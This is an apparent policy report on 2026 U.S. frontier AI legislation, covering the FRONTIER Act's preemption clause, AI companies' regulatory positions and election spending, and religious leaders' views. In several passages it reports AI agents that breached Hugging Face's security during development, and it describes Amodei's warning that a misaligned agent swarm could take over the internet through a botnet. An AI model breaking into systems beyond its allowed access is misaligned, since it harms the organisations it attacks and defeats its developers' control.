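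Other Democrats, including Ted Lieu and his fellow co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, said that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. More than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to AI Brief's *Trahan faces backlash over federal AI regulation draft* (2026). Thirty-six state attorneys general had jointly opposed any broad preemption of AI laws, according to Clubic.

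Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July. Section 9(b) of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. California's training-data law would probably survive, since it isn't about catastrophic risk. The states' whistleblower protections, which fall outside the three areas and aren't replaced by the Act, would probably survive too.

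In one respect, though, Section 9 goes further than the draft, because it has no expiry date.

The clause's most important word may be "new". If it means new since Congress passed the act, the clause would override only later state laws and leave those of California, New York and Illinois in force. If it means additional to the federal duties, the clause would also override those three laws wherever they require more than the federal act. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office names all three as the clause's targets, which supports the broader reading. But judges start from the text, and it is odd to call a law already in force "new". Congress could settle this by writing "additional" instead or by giving a date.

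On the broader reading, the clause would also leave temporary gaps in regulation. Section 9 would apply from the day of enactment, but large developers would have a year to publish a safety framework, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. For up to six months, California could not enforce its reporting rule, and the federal replacement might not exist yet. Congress could avoid this by delaying each part of the bar on state law until the matching federal duty begins.

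The bar on state incident reporting is also wider than the federal reporting duty. Developers would have to report four kinds of critical safety incident involving frontier models to the Commerce Department, but states could no longer require reports of any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whatever the model's size. For example, if the breach of Australia's Medicare portal did not count as a loss of control, federal law would not require a report of a similar breach at an American hospital, and no state could pass a law aimed at AI developers requiring one.

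Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' incident reports and sue over violations, seeking the same fines as the federal attorney general. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended a similar arrangement in the June draft as a single standard with several enforcers, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". But under the Act, if the federal attorney general sues over the same violation, the state's case must stop until the federal one ends. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore block a tougher state by filing its own suit and settling for very little.

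### A reporting deadline under a ceiling and a floor

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a rewritten bill that would replace Section 9(b)'s ceiling with a floor, so more protective state laws would stand. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

Incident reporting illustrates the difference. Suppose federal law gives developers 15 days to report an incident, as the June draft did, while one state requires a report within 72 hours and another allows 30 days. A developer learns of an incident on the morning of 1 March.

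| State deadline | Under a ceiling | Under a floor | With no preemption clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | State rule falls; report by 16 March | State rule stands; report to the state by 4 March | Both rules apply; report to the state by 4 March |
| 30 days | State rule falls; report by 16 March | State rule falls; report by 16 March | Both rules apply; report federally by 16 March and to the state by 31 March |

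The ceiling column uses the broader reading of Section 9(b). Under the narrower reading, a 72-hour law that had already been enacted would still apply.

If the federal law had no preemption clause, neither state law would make it impossible for a developer to comply with federal law too. A developer could meet a 72-hour state deadline and a 15-day federal one by reporting to both governments within 72 hours. It might argue that Congress chose 15 days to allow a proper investigation and that the shorter deadline frustrates this purpose, but a court would want evidence that Congress meant to guarantee developers the full 15 days.

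The last two columns are almost the same. On deadlines, a floor does little beyond saving developers from filing a second, slower report. That suits states that want strict rules, but it gives companies that want a single national rulebook little reason to support the bill. It may also help explain why Obernolte had not endorsed the rewrite by 1 December.

The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline is at least as strict as any of the three states' deadlines. Making it a ceiling would stop a state from later choosing 24 hours, but it would not lengthen any deadline now in law.

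### Who decides which law is more protective?

Whole laws are harder to rank than deadlines. SB 53 gives developers longer to report incidents than the FRONTIER Act does and covers fewer of them, but it has a broader ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A judge who compared the two laws as wholes might find SB 53 weaker and displace all of it. A judge who compared them provision by provision would keep that ban and discard California's deadline. The second method protects more people, but it leaves developers to work out which parts of each state's law still apply.

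Even two versions of a single provision can be hard to rank. A 24-hour reporting deadline gets a warning to officials sooner than a 72-hour one, but the report may be wrong, and writing it takes staff away from containing the incident. Frequent audits by inexperienced auditors might protect the public less than one good audit a year.

Congress could leave these questions to the courts, which would take years and might reach different answers in different parts of the country. It could also write a test into the law, as federal health privacy rules do. Those rules leave "more stringent" state laws in force and define the phrase for particular subjects, such as patients' access to their own records. A frontier AI law could state that a shorter deadline, a wider list of incidents or a larger fine counts as more protective.

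Another option is to let an agency decide which state rules can stand. The June explainer from Trahan's office named the Clean Air Act as a model for shared enforcement, and that act also has a procedure for allowing stricter state rules on new cars. States generally can't set their own emission standards, but California can ask the Environmental Protection Agency for a waiver if it determines that its standards are at least as protective overall as the federal ones. The agency must grant the waiver unless that determination is arbitrary or the request fails one of two other tests. Even so, the first Trump administration withdrew a waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. If the Commerce Department had the same role for AI, whether SB 53 stayed in force could depend on who was president.

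Under California's SB 53, a state office can designate a federal incident reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies California's requirement as well. This removes duplicate paperwork without preemption, but only if the state agrees that the federal rule meets that standard.

### The case for one standard

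State legislators were considering more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued at a Washington panel on 1 December that companies need rules they can follow in all 50 states. He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also worries that states will define AI products differently, and that small businesses will withdraw from states where compliance is too hard.

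Schruers is right that some state rules conflict, and that a company can't resolve the conflict by following the strictest one. But his examples come from consumer services. The three state frontier laws share much of their wording, exempt small businesses from their heaviest duties, and differ mainly in degree. A developer can comply with all three by meeting the shortest deadline and commissioning the audit Illinois requires.

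A better argument for a national standard is that a frontier developer trains a model once and releases it everywhere. If Illinois requires an audit, people in Texas get a model from an audited company although their legislators never voted for the audit. Obernolte and Trahan make a related point in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". A model stolen from a laboratory in San Francisco could be used against a power grid in Ohio, and federal agencies have the intelligence and the legal reach to respond. These are good reasons for a federal law but weaker reasons for a ceiling that bars stricter state rules, because a state that asks for an additional report doesn't stop federal agencies from acting.

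### The case for state experiment

Doug Fiefia, the Republican state representative behind the Utah bill that the White House opposed, called the states "laboratories of democracy" on the same panel. Congress can watch what they try and copy what works.

The FRONTIER Act is evidence for this. It takes most of its framework duty from California, its 72-hour deadline from the later state laws and its yearly audit from Illinois. If the Senate hadn't voted 99 to 1 to drop the ten-year moratorium in July 2025, Congress would have had far less to copy. CSIS adds that states have filtered proposals, since the most demanding bills failed while modest ones close to industry practice became law.

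The state laws are too new to show whether they work, however. Only SB 53 is in force, and Illinois's audits are more than a year away. A federal ceiling on state rules enacted next year would end the audits before they produced any reports.

The comparison with a laboratory also works less well for catastrophic risks. States can learn from a neighbour's poor rule on chatbots for children, but if a state's frontier law fails to prevent a catastrophe, the damage may fall on people in every state.

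Fiefia partly agrees. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states, which is close to the division in Section 9. But he plans to reintroduce his own bill on safety plans and incident reports. He also objected to the June draft's three-year bar on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That objection applies more strongly to a bar with no end date.

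### Preemption in exchange for a strong law

Some supporters of strong rules would accept limits on state powers in exchange for the right federal law. ARI includes narrow, conditional preemption among its principles for a federal framework. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, praised the FRONTIER Act's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. ARI was less enthusiastic, and its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of its rules.

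Butler told the panel that Congress should match the strongest protections any state has passed. With a law that strong, he argued, ordinary conflict preemption could settle any direct clashes, so Congress would not need a broad clause such as Section 9(b).

The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to meeting Butler's standard. It matches the best state laws on deadlines and yearly audits, and it exceeds them by making developers report a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. It falls short on misleading statements and whistleblowers, but Congress could fix both by copying SB 53. Matching current state laws would still not protect against future risks if states could no longer add to them and Congress was slow to act. An expiry date on the federal limit on state laws would help, because Congress would have to renew the limit or let states regulate again.

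None of the three panellists predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some movement, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one in 12 months, and Butler did not expect the president to sign one in that time. By then, developers will have been following New York's and Illinois's laws for most of 2027. A federal law that only repeats those duties will benefit them less, and they will have more reason to seek a weaker one.

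## What rules do the AI companies themselves support?

In early 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House for protection from state AI laws. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were asking Congress for mandatory federal rules, and the head of Google DeepMind had published a plan that both companies praised. The companies still disagree about what the rules should contain, and some have opposed or undercut rules similar to those they now request.

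### OpenAI

OpenAI has changed its position more than once. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. In March 2025, while the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed that developers work with the federal government voluntarily and get relief from state AI laws in return. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

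In June 2026, OpenAI again backed compulsory rules, publishing a blueprint for a federal framework. It wrote that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules, according to MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026). CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) reports that the government would evaluate the most capable models before release, but regulators would not decide whether a company could deploy them. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised this plan, under which CAISI would do the testing, because a developer could deploy a model if CAISI missed its deadline. A developer could also deploy a model after an alarming result, though it might struggle to justify that decision if something went wrong.

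In August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53. One of the proposed rules would fill a gap in the state laws. If a model got past another organisation's security during development or testing and reached protected systems or confidential information, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing.

OpenAI made its fullest request on 9 September, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The rules would cover testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports, and would apply only to the "handful" of laboratories at the frontier. Lehane also wants governments to set standards for when development should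 slow or stop, but doesn't specify who could order a company to stop.

The September post does not ask Congress to preempt state law. Lehane prefers what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar laws and Congress later turns them into a national standard. He adds that harmonising these laws should not prevent them from changing. This position is a large change from March 2025, though he supports state action only "until Congress acts" and does not say what should happen to stricter state laws afterwards.

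In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, go further in general terms, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has asked for federal rules more consistently, and for stricter ones over time. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and asked instead for a federal duty to disclose safety plans (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). A year later the company said it was time "to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

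The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published that month would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would also cover well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell, which the state laws exempt from writing a safety framework.

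Covered companies would have to publish a risk report every six months and let an independent evaluator publish a review of it. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

Anthropic was less sure about how to stop a dangerous model, and listed options. Under one, an agency could act only on specified grounds, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, not on its own view of the danger. Under another, the agency would have to sue.

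The framework would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, a weaker requirement than the 72-hour deadline already in law in New York and Illinois. Anthropic also proposes letting Congress preempt state law on specific subjects, including incident reporting, once a federal law meets or exceeds the framework's measures. A federal law with a 15-day deadline could therefore meet that condition and replace New York's 72-hour deadline with a longer one.

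On 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not calculate the probability of this happening.

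He had thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two would be useful. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
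3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. So even a company that trusts its competitors has a reason to want a law.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them:

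- Developers assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or its licensed auditors test models, and officials can block training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
- A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator can extend the wait.
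- Officials can halt models whose safeguards do not match their capabilities.

The second and fifth principles go well beyond OpenAI's June blueprint. Amodei also wrote that a federal law should "primarily" be a floor for state laws. Weeks earlier, Anthropic's draft bill had included a clause overriding some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts. The two positions are compatible because "primarily" allows exceptions, but these statements don't show which one Anthropic's lobbyists are presenting in Congress.

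### The other companies and Andreessen Horowitz

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own proposal in July 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called its prescriptions "remarkably similar" to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party testing. That agreement does not settle whether a bad result should block a release, which is the main difference between OpenAI's June position and Anthropic's November one.

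Microsoft went further in 2023 and proposed licences for highly capable models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk, who owns xAI, endorsed Amodei's September essay but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from public use. A rule based on that idea would not have prevented the summer's breaches, which happened before release.

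Nvidia sells chips to all these companies and gains from faster development whichever of them wins. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in December 2025 for one federal standard, saying that state-by-state rules would bring the industry to a halt. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI start-ups, wants government to regulate harmful uses of AI but not its development. By that principle, most of the duties in SB 53 would be misdirected.

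### The employees' letter

In July 2026 employees of the frontier companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, whose title Amodei later borrowed. The employees asked for tools that would help the world "pace" AI development, and warned about systems that design their successors faster than people can understand or control them. More than 1,200 people had signed the letter by 29 July (Fortune, 2026).

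*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a page on the code-sharing site GitHub, has a copy of the list saved the day before. The copy has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, and 267 people signed anonymously.

The letter does not call for a ban, and Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". They want the companies to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support. Many of the signers presumably own shares in their employers, so even a later slowdown could cost them money. That makes the letter better evidence of sincere concern than a statement from a company's policy department, although three-quarters of the signatures came from only two companies.

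### What the companies did about actual bills

A company can support regulation in general without committing to any particular rule. California's SB 1047 was a harder test of that support because it would have required safety plans, yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk supported the bill.

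OpenAI now supports independent audits in Massachusetts and the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Lehane admits that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the bills it backed in September, and says it reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. The admission is creditable, but all four California bills he endorsed then had already passed the legislature, so his endorsement could influence only the governor. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that Newsom signed two of them.

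Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, but its compliance with the law has drawn criticism. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which he regards as the company's real framework. California probably can't enforce promises that appear only in that policy.

Mowshowitz also doubts that the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI have the full access that both companies promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait between finishing a frontier model and using it to improve the next one, less than a quarter of the minimum it wants in law. It has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. But it released two new frontier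 models in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

Federal lobbying reports are of limited help in judging which rules the companies support. A company must list the bills it lobbied on and its total spending, but it doesn't have to disclose which side it took or what amendments it wanted.

### Election money

Political committees make it easier to see who is on which side. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who gave with his wife, Anna. It first targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta also set up its own committees in 2025 to support industry-friendly candidates.

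On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The group is part of a network started by two former congressmen, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson. Carson also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation.

OpenAI now lists the RAISE Act among the laws it has supported, but its president, Brockman, used his own money to help fund a campaign against the man who wrote it. A legislator considering a similar bill elsewhere would probably give more weight to the campaign than to the endorsement. Anthropic's spending is at least consistent with its public position.

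The committees' record of wins and losses would not show how much influence they had. Donors often back candidates who would have won anyway, and voters in November had many other reasons to choose Democrats. A committee can also succeed without winning a race if other legislators drop their bills for fear of becoming the next target.

### Why would a company ask for regulation?

The companies say they support rules because they are worried about the risks. They might also want one national rule in place of many state ones, or rules that are harder for their competitors to follow. A company can have all three motives, but they should lead it to different positions on particular questions.

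| Proposal | If worried about risk | If it wants one national rule | If it wants an advantage over rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A federal floor with stricter state laws left standing | Supports | Opposes | Depends on whom the state laws cover |
| Exemptions for small developers | Supports if their models are weak | Indifferent | Opposes |
| A delay that falls mainly on the leading company | Supports | Indifferent if it applies nationwide | Opposes if it is the leader |

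OpenAI's 2025 requests are best explained by a wish for one national rule, because it offered only voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from state regulation. It returned to supporting compulsory rules in June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't explain that change. Its further requests in August and September came after the breach and could reflect concern about risk. They could also reflect a simpler political calculation, since Congress was more likely to act after the breaches, and a company that expects regulation has good reason to help write it. Fortune (2026) quotes one expert who thought that preventing a catastrophe might be part of OpenAI's intention in California, but only part.

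Commercial motives could explain Anthropic's position too. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero mentions the theory that Amodei's September essay was marketing for the company's share sale. He also argues that because OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier, a general slowdown might benefit them by keeping others from catching up. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, as David Sacks has.

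Two of Anthropic's proposals are hard to reconcile with that charge. Fines that rise with revenue cost the largest companies most, and the waiting period would mainly bind whichever company builds a much more capable model. If Anthropic finished such a model on 1 March, a 90-day wait would prevent it from using the model to improve a successor until 30 May, while a rival with a weaker model kept working and caught up. Anthropic would expect to gain from this only if it thought OpenAI would be in the lead more often.

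Another proposal in the framework does help the incumbents. It would create channels for large developers to warn the government and one another about distillation. There are security reasons for this, but it would also protect those developers' sales from cheaper imitations.

### Do revenue thresholds rule out the capture explanation?

Amodei points to the $500 million threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act as protection for smaller companies, according to Lawfare. Start-ups reply that they still face higher compliance costs. One reason may be that large developers can pass their duties on to customers through contracts. Baker Botts expects Anthropic's draft bill to affect the terms on which businesses buy AI tools, even if the bill doesn't cover those businesses.

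Most start-ups don't compete at the frontier. The rival that could threaten OpenAI or Anthropic is a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and few customers. If reports, evaluations and the staff to manage them cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion. For a laboratory that spends $1.2 billion a year on research and sells nothing, it is about 4% of the research budget. The state laws would spare this laboratory most of the cost because their thresholds depend only on revenue, whereas Anthropic's framework would impose it because the laboratory spends more than $1 billion.

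A revenue threshold makes the capture explanation much weaker for the state laws that OpenAI and Anthropic support, and somewhat weaker for Anthropic's framework. The spending test is still a good idea, since a new laboratory's model can be as dangerous as an established company's. Congress could reduce the disadvantage to new entrants by paying for their first evaluations, or by charging every covered company in proportion to its revenue. Anthropic's framework already suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators, which an incumbent trying to keep rivals out would have little reason to propose.

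Companies' actions while a bill is still undecided would be better evidence of their motives. The amendments they request in private would reveal the most, especially any that weaken a duty they have praised in public. Representative Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act is a good test for all of them because it keeps the audits and emergency orders but drops the single national rule. A company that mainly wanted to avoid state regulation would lose interest in the bill.

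## What do religious leaders and bodies argue?

AI companies have money at stake in any rule they propose. Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, whose diocese includes much of Silicon Valley, thinks this helps explain why they have begun talking to the Catholic Church. "We have nothing to gain from AI," he told the reporter Gina Christian in *'We all have a voice' on AI*. That is slightly overstated, because Catholic hospitals may save money by using AI, and they treat more than one in seven US patients each day, according to AP's *US Catholic bishops new AI task force urges regulation, worker protections*. But the church doesn't sell a frontier model or compete with anyone who does.

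Religious leaders may ask the government for a law on AI, propose a voluntary norm for people or companies, or invite believers to reflect on AI. Only a law can create a binding external rule, but the popular word "guardrails" can mean either a law or a norm.

### The pope on public authority

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* is the most prominent religious text on AI. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching, often for readers outside the church too. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) announced it on 25 May and says it is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence.

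Leo XIV signed the letter on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers. In 1891 many employers regarded wages and hours as a private matter between themselves and their workers. Leo XIII defended private property and warned against an overbearing state, but he also wrote that when a group suffers harm that nothing else can prevent, "the public authority must step in to deal with it." The date suggests that Leo XIV similarly sees AI as a matter for governments as well as for the consciences of engineers.

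Part of *Magnifica Humanitas* concerns personal ethics. Leo writes of "the pressing duty to remain profoundly human", which a teacher or a programmer can carry out without any change in the law. He also asks people to "build forms of cooperation", a phrase that USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses to explain the bishops' meeting with technology companies. Such cooperation is a norm rather than a legal requirement. But AP reports that the encyclical also called for robust AI regulation, so Leo doesn't consider personal virtue enough.

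His predecessor, Pope Francis, was more specific about the legal form. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, he asked countries to adopt "a binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI.

Neither request specifies which bill a member of Congress should support. A legislator could answer a call for robust regulation with compulsory audits, emergency orders or a licence. Catholic teaching generally leaves such choices to prudential judgement, its term for deciding how to apply a moral principle to particular facts. Catholics who agree that AI must serve people can therefore disagree about the FRONTIER Act without rejecting the pope's teaching.

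### Dignity, the common good and subsidiarity

Three ideas from Catholic social teaching do most of the work in these arguments.

Human dignity is the worth every person has by being human, whatever they can do or earn. In Catholic teaching it comes from God, who made people in his image, but many secular human rights documents rely on a similar idea. Human dignity limits what a government or company may do to some people for the benefit of others.

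The principle of dignity would matter for the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, who would weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. Someone who starts from dignity would also ask whether bystanders had agreed to the danger and whether the developer could have reduced it. The principle allows some risk, since a society that allows cars accepts some pedestrian deaths, but it requires a justification that the people at risk could reasonably accept.

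The common good is the set of social conditions that let people and groups flourish. Clean air is part of it, and so is a hospital system that criminals can't easily shut down. The idea gives religious support to the economic argument about harm to outsiders, but it also gives a moral reason not to delay a useful model.

The principle of subsidiarity concerns who should act. Pope Pius XI gave the classic statement of it in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), calling it an injustice for a larger body to take over what a smaller one can do for itself. John Paul II added in *Centesimus Annus* (1991) that the larger body should support the smaller one in need and coordinate its work with the rest of society's.

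People who favour state AI laws can use the first half of this principle to argue that Congress has no good reason to stop California, which already requires developers to publish safety plans. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an opinion piece against the ten-year moratorium, cites Leo's warning that AI is one of the defining challenges of the age. But that warning doesn't show which level of government should deal with AI.

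Under the principle of subsidiarity, a larger body has a duty to help when a smaller one can't do a job. People who want national rules can cite this duty, because addressing some risks requires classified information or action against a foreign government, which are beyond any U.S. state's reach.

The principle therefore works best when lawmakers apply it to one duty at a time. A state can receive incident reports and fine a company that fails to file them, while the federal government is better placed to test for weapons risks. That division fits a federal floor better than a federal ceiling. Justifying a ceiling would require evidence that stricter state rules were interfering with one another or with the national effort.

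Subsidiarity also applies below the level of the state, to families, professions and businesses. David Sacks could use it to argue that companies should govern themselves wherever they can. The reply is that the principle protects a smaller body only in jobs it can do, and the companies kept their 2023 commitments unevenly.

### What the US bishops have asked of Congress

The bishops made their first detailed request to Congress before the encyclical. On 9 June 2025, six committee chairmen of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) sent congressional leaders a letter on AI. The Senate was then considering the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to ACI Prensa's *Obispos de EE.UU. al Congreso*. The bishops wrote that they were not technical experts, and they offered ethical principles and points for lawmakers to consider.

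Some of those points would need legislation. The Blaze's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026) lists human oversight of employment decisions and weapons systems, protection for children online, and public accountability when governments use AI. The bishops also warned about the water and power that data centres consume. Most of these requests concern how people use AI, so a frontier developer could satisfy nearly all of them and still train a dangerous model without telling anyone.

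The U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Positions on Artificial Intelligence* states that the conference's communications committee supports legislation "to create a regulatory framework for AI ethics" covering data protection, accountability, bias and employment. "Accountability" could mean anything from a published safety plan to a lawsuit.

The bishops have been most specific about child safety. In March 2026, Edward Burns and William Byrne, who each chaired a USCCB committee, asked House members to pursue the Kids Online Safety Act, which deals with online platforms and their young users (Burns and Byrne, 2026, *USCCB Letter on the Kids Online Safety Act*). They argued that platforms often put engagement ahead of safety and that lawmakers had to act urgently.

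The bishops returned to Congress on 16 September, a few days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. The conference's governing committee first met technology companies and approved the AI task force that Cantú chairs. More than a dozen bishops then went to Capitol Hill to urge "meaningful safety guardrails" on AI, according to Angelus News' *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning*. They promoted the Kids Online Safety Act, according to Scanlon (2026) in *In AI guardrails push, US bishops advocate for Kids Online Safety Act*.

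The bishops have asked for guardrails in general and made a specific request about children. A child safety law could do a lot of good, but it wouldn't make OpenAI report a loss of control or let an official stop a dangerous model. The bishops haven't yet said whether the church supports audits, emergency orders or a ban on superintelligence.

The Pillar, a Catholic news site, also found it unclear in *What’s the task for the USCCB’s AI task force?* which policies the bishops would back. It expected them to join calls for a slowdown and for independent safety reviewers, perhaps modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board. That board investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents and recommends changes, but it can't issue regulations. An equivalent for AI could have set the scope of its own inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to change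 anything.

Cantú told the bishops at their November meeting in Baltimore that the task force would help lobby for "clear guardrails on the development and use of AI". Including development matters because a duty on development can apply before a model has any users. He named no bill. Charles Camosy, a theologian who advises the task force, has called AI regulation in the near and medium term "almost unimaginable" in Washington, according to The Pillar. Camosy wrote that before the midterms, but Trump's veto is still an obstacle.

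The bishops also adopted an investment policy that doesn't depend on Congress. Under their new guidelines, the conference will not invest in companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person", AP reports. Other Catholic institutions use the same guidelines, so the policy could affect more money than the conference controls. Its effect will depend on who decides that a company fails this standard and on what evidence. Without published tests, one fund manager could sell shares in a developer while another kept them under the same guidelines.

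Some Catholic documents on AI offer moral guidance without calling for legislation. The USCCB lists ten steps for keeping AI at the service of humanity, including defending truth, protecting privacy and ensuring transparency. These steps would become legal duties only if a legislature enacted them. Catholic News Agency's *Bishops warn artificial intelligence ‘can never replicate the soul’* describes a pastoral letter in which bishops from Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C., urge Christians to discern how to live the Gospel amid the new technology.

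Critics may doubt that clergy know enough to advise on AI rules. Cantú accepts the point, saying of bishops and technology that "we don't know much", though they are learning quickly. He told Christian in September that he had learned everything he knew about AI in the previous five months. A bishop doesn't need to understand model training to say that a company shouldn't expose strangers to a serious danger without their consent. But the choice between prior approval and an emergency power depends largely on how often each would go wrong, which bishops can't work out from theology.

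### An evangelical appeal to Trump

In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders and Samuel Rodriguez of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, organised an open letter to President Trump titled "Christianity in the Age of AI: An Appeal for Wise Leadership". Fox News counts 18 pastors and faith leaders among the signers, while The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* puts the number at about a dozen.

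The signers wanted America to develop AI quickly and win the race, but they warned against "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that no one knows how to control". They thought a country could lead in useful tools, such as AI that helps find cures, without building autonomous machines that escape their makers.

That distinction was easier to draw in 2025 than it is now. The company that built the agents that broke into Hugging Face sells similar agents as tools for office work. Developers compete partly by making their tools more autonomous, so a government that wants both victory and restraint needs a way to tell when a tool has become too independent, which the signers didn't propose.

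The letter asked Trump to set up an advisory council, or assign an existing body, to consider "not only what AI CAN do but also what it SHOULD do". Its members would include people of faith, ethicists and others whose main concern was not commercial. Such a council would be external to the companies, but its advice would not be binding. The letter therefore asks for a norm and a place in the discussion, and leaves any decision about law to the president.

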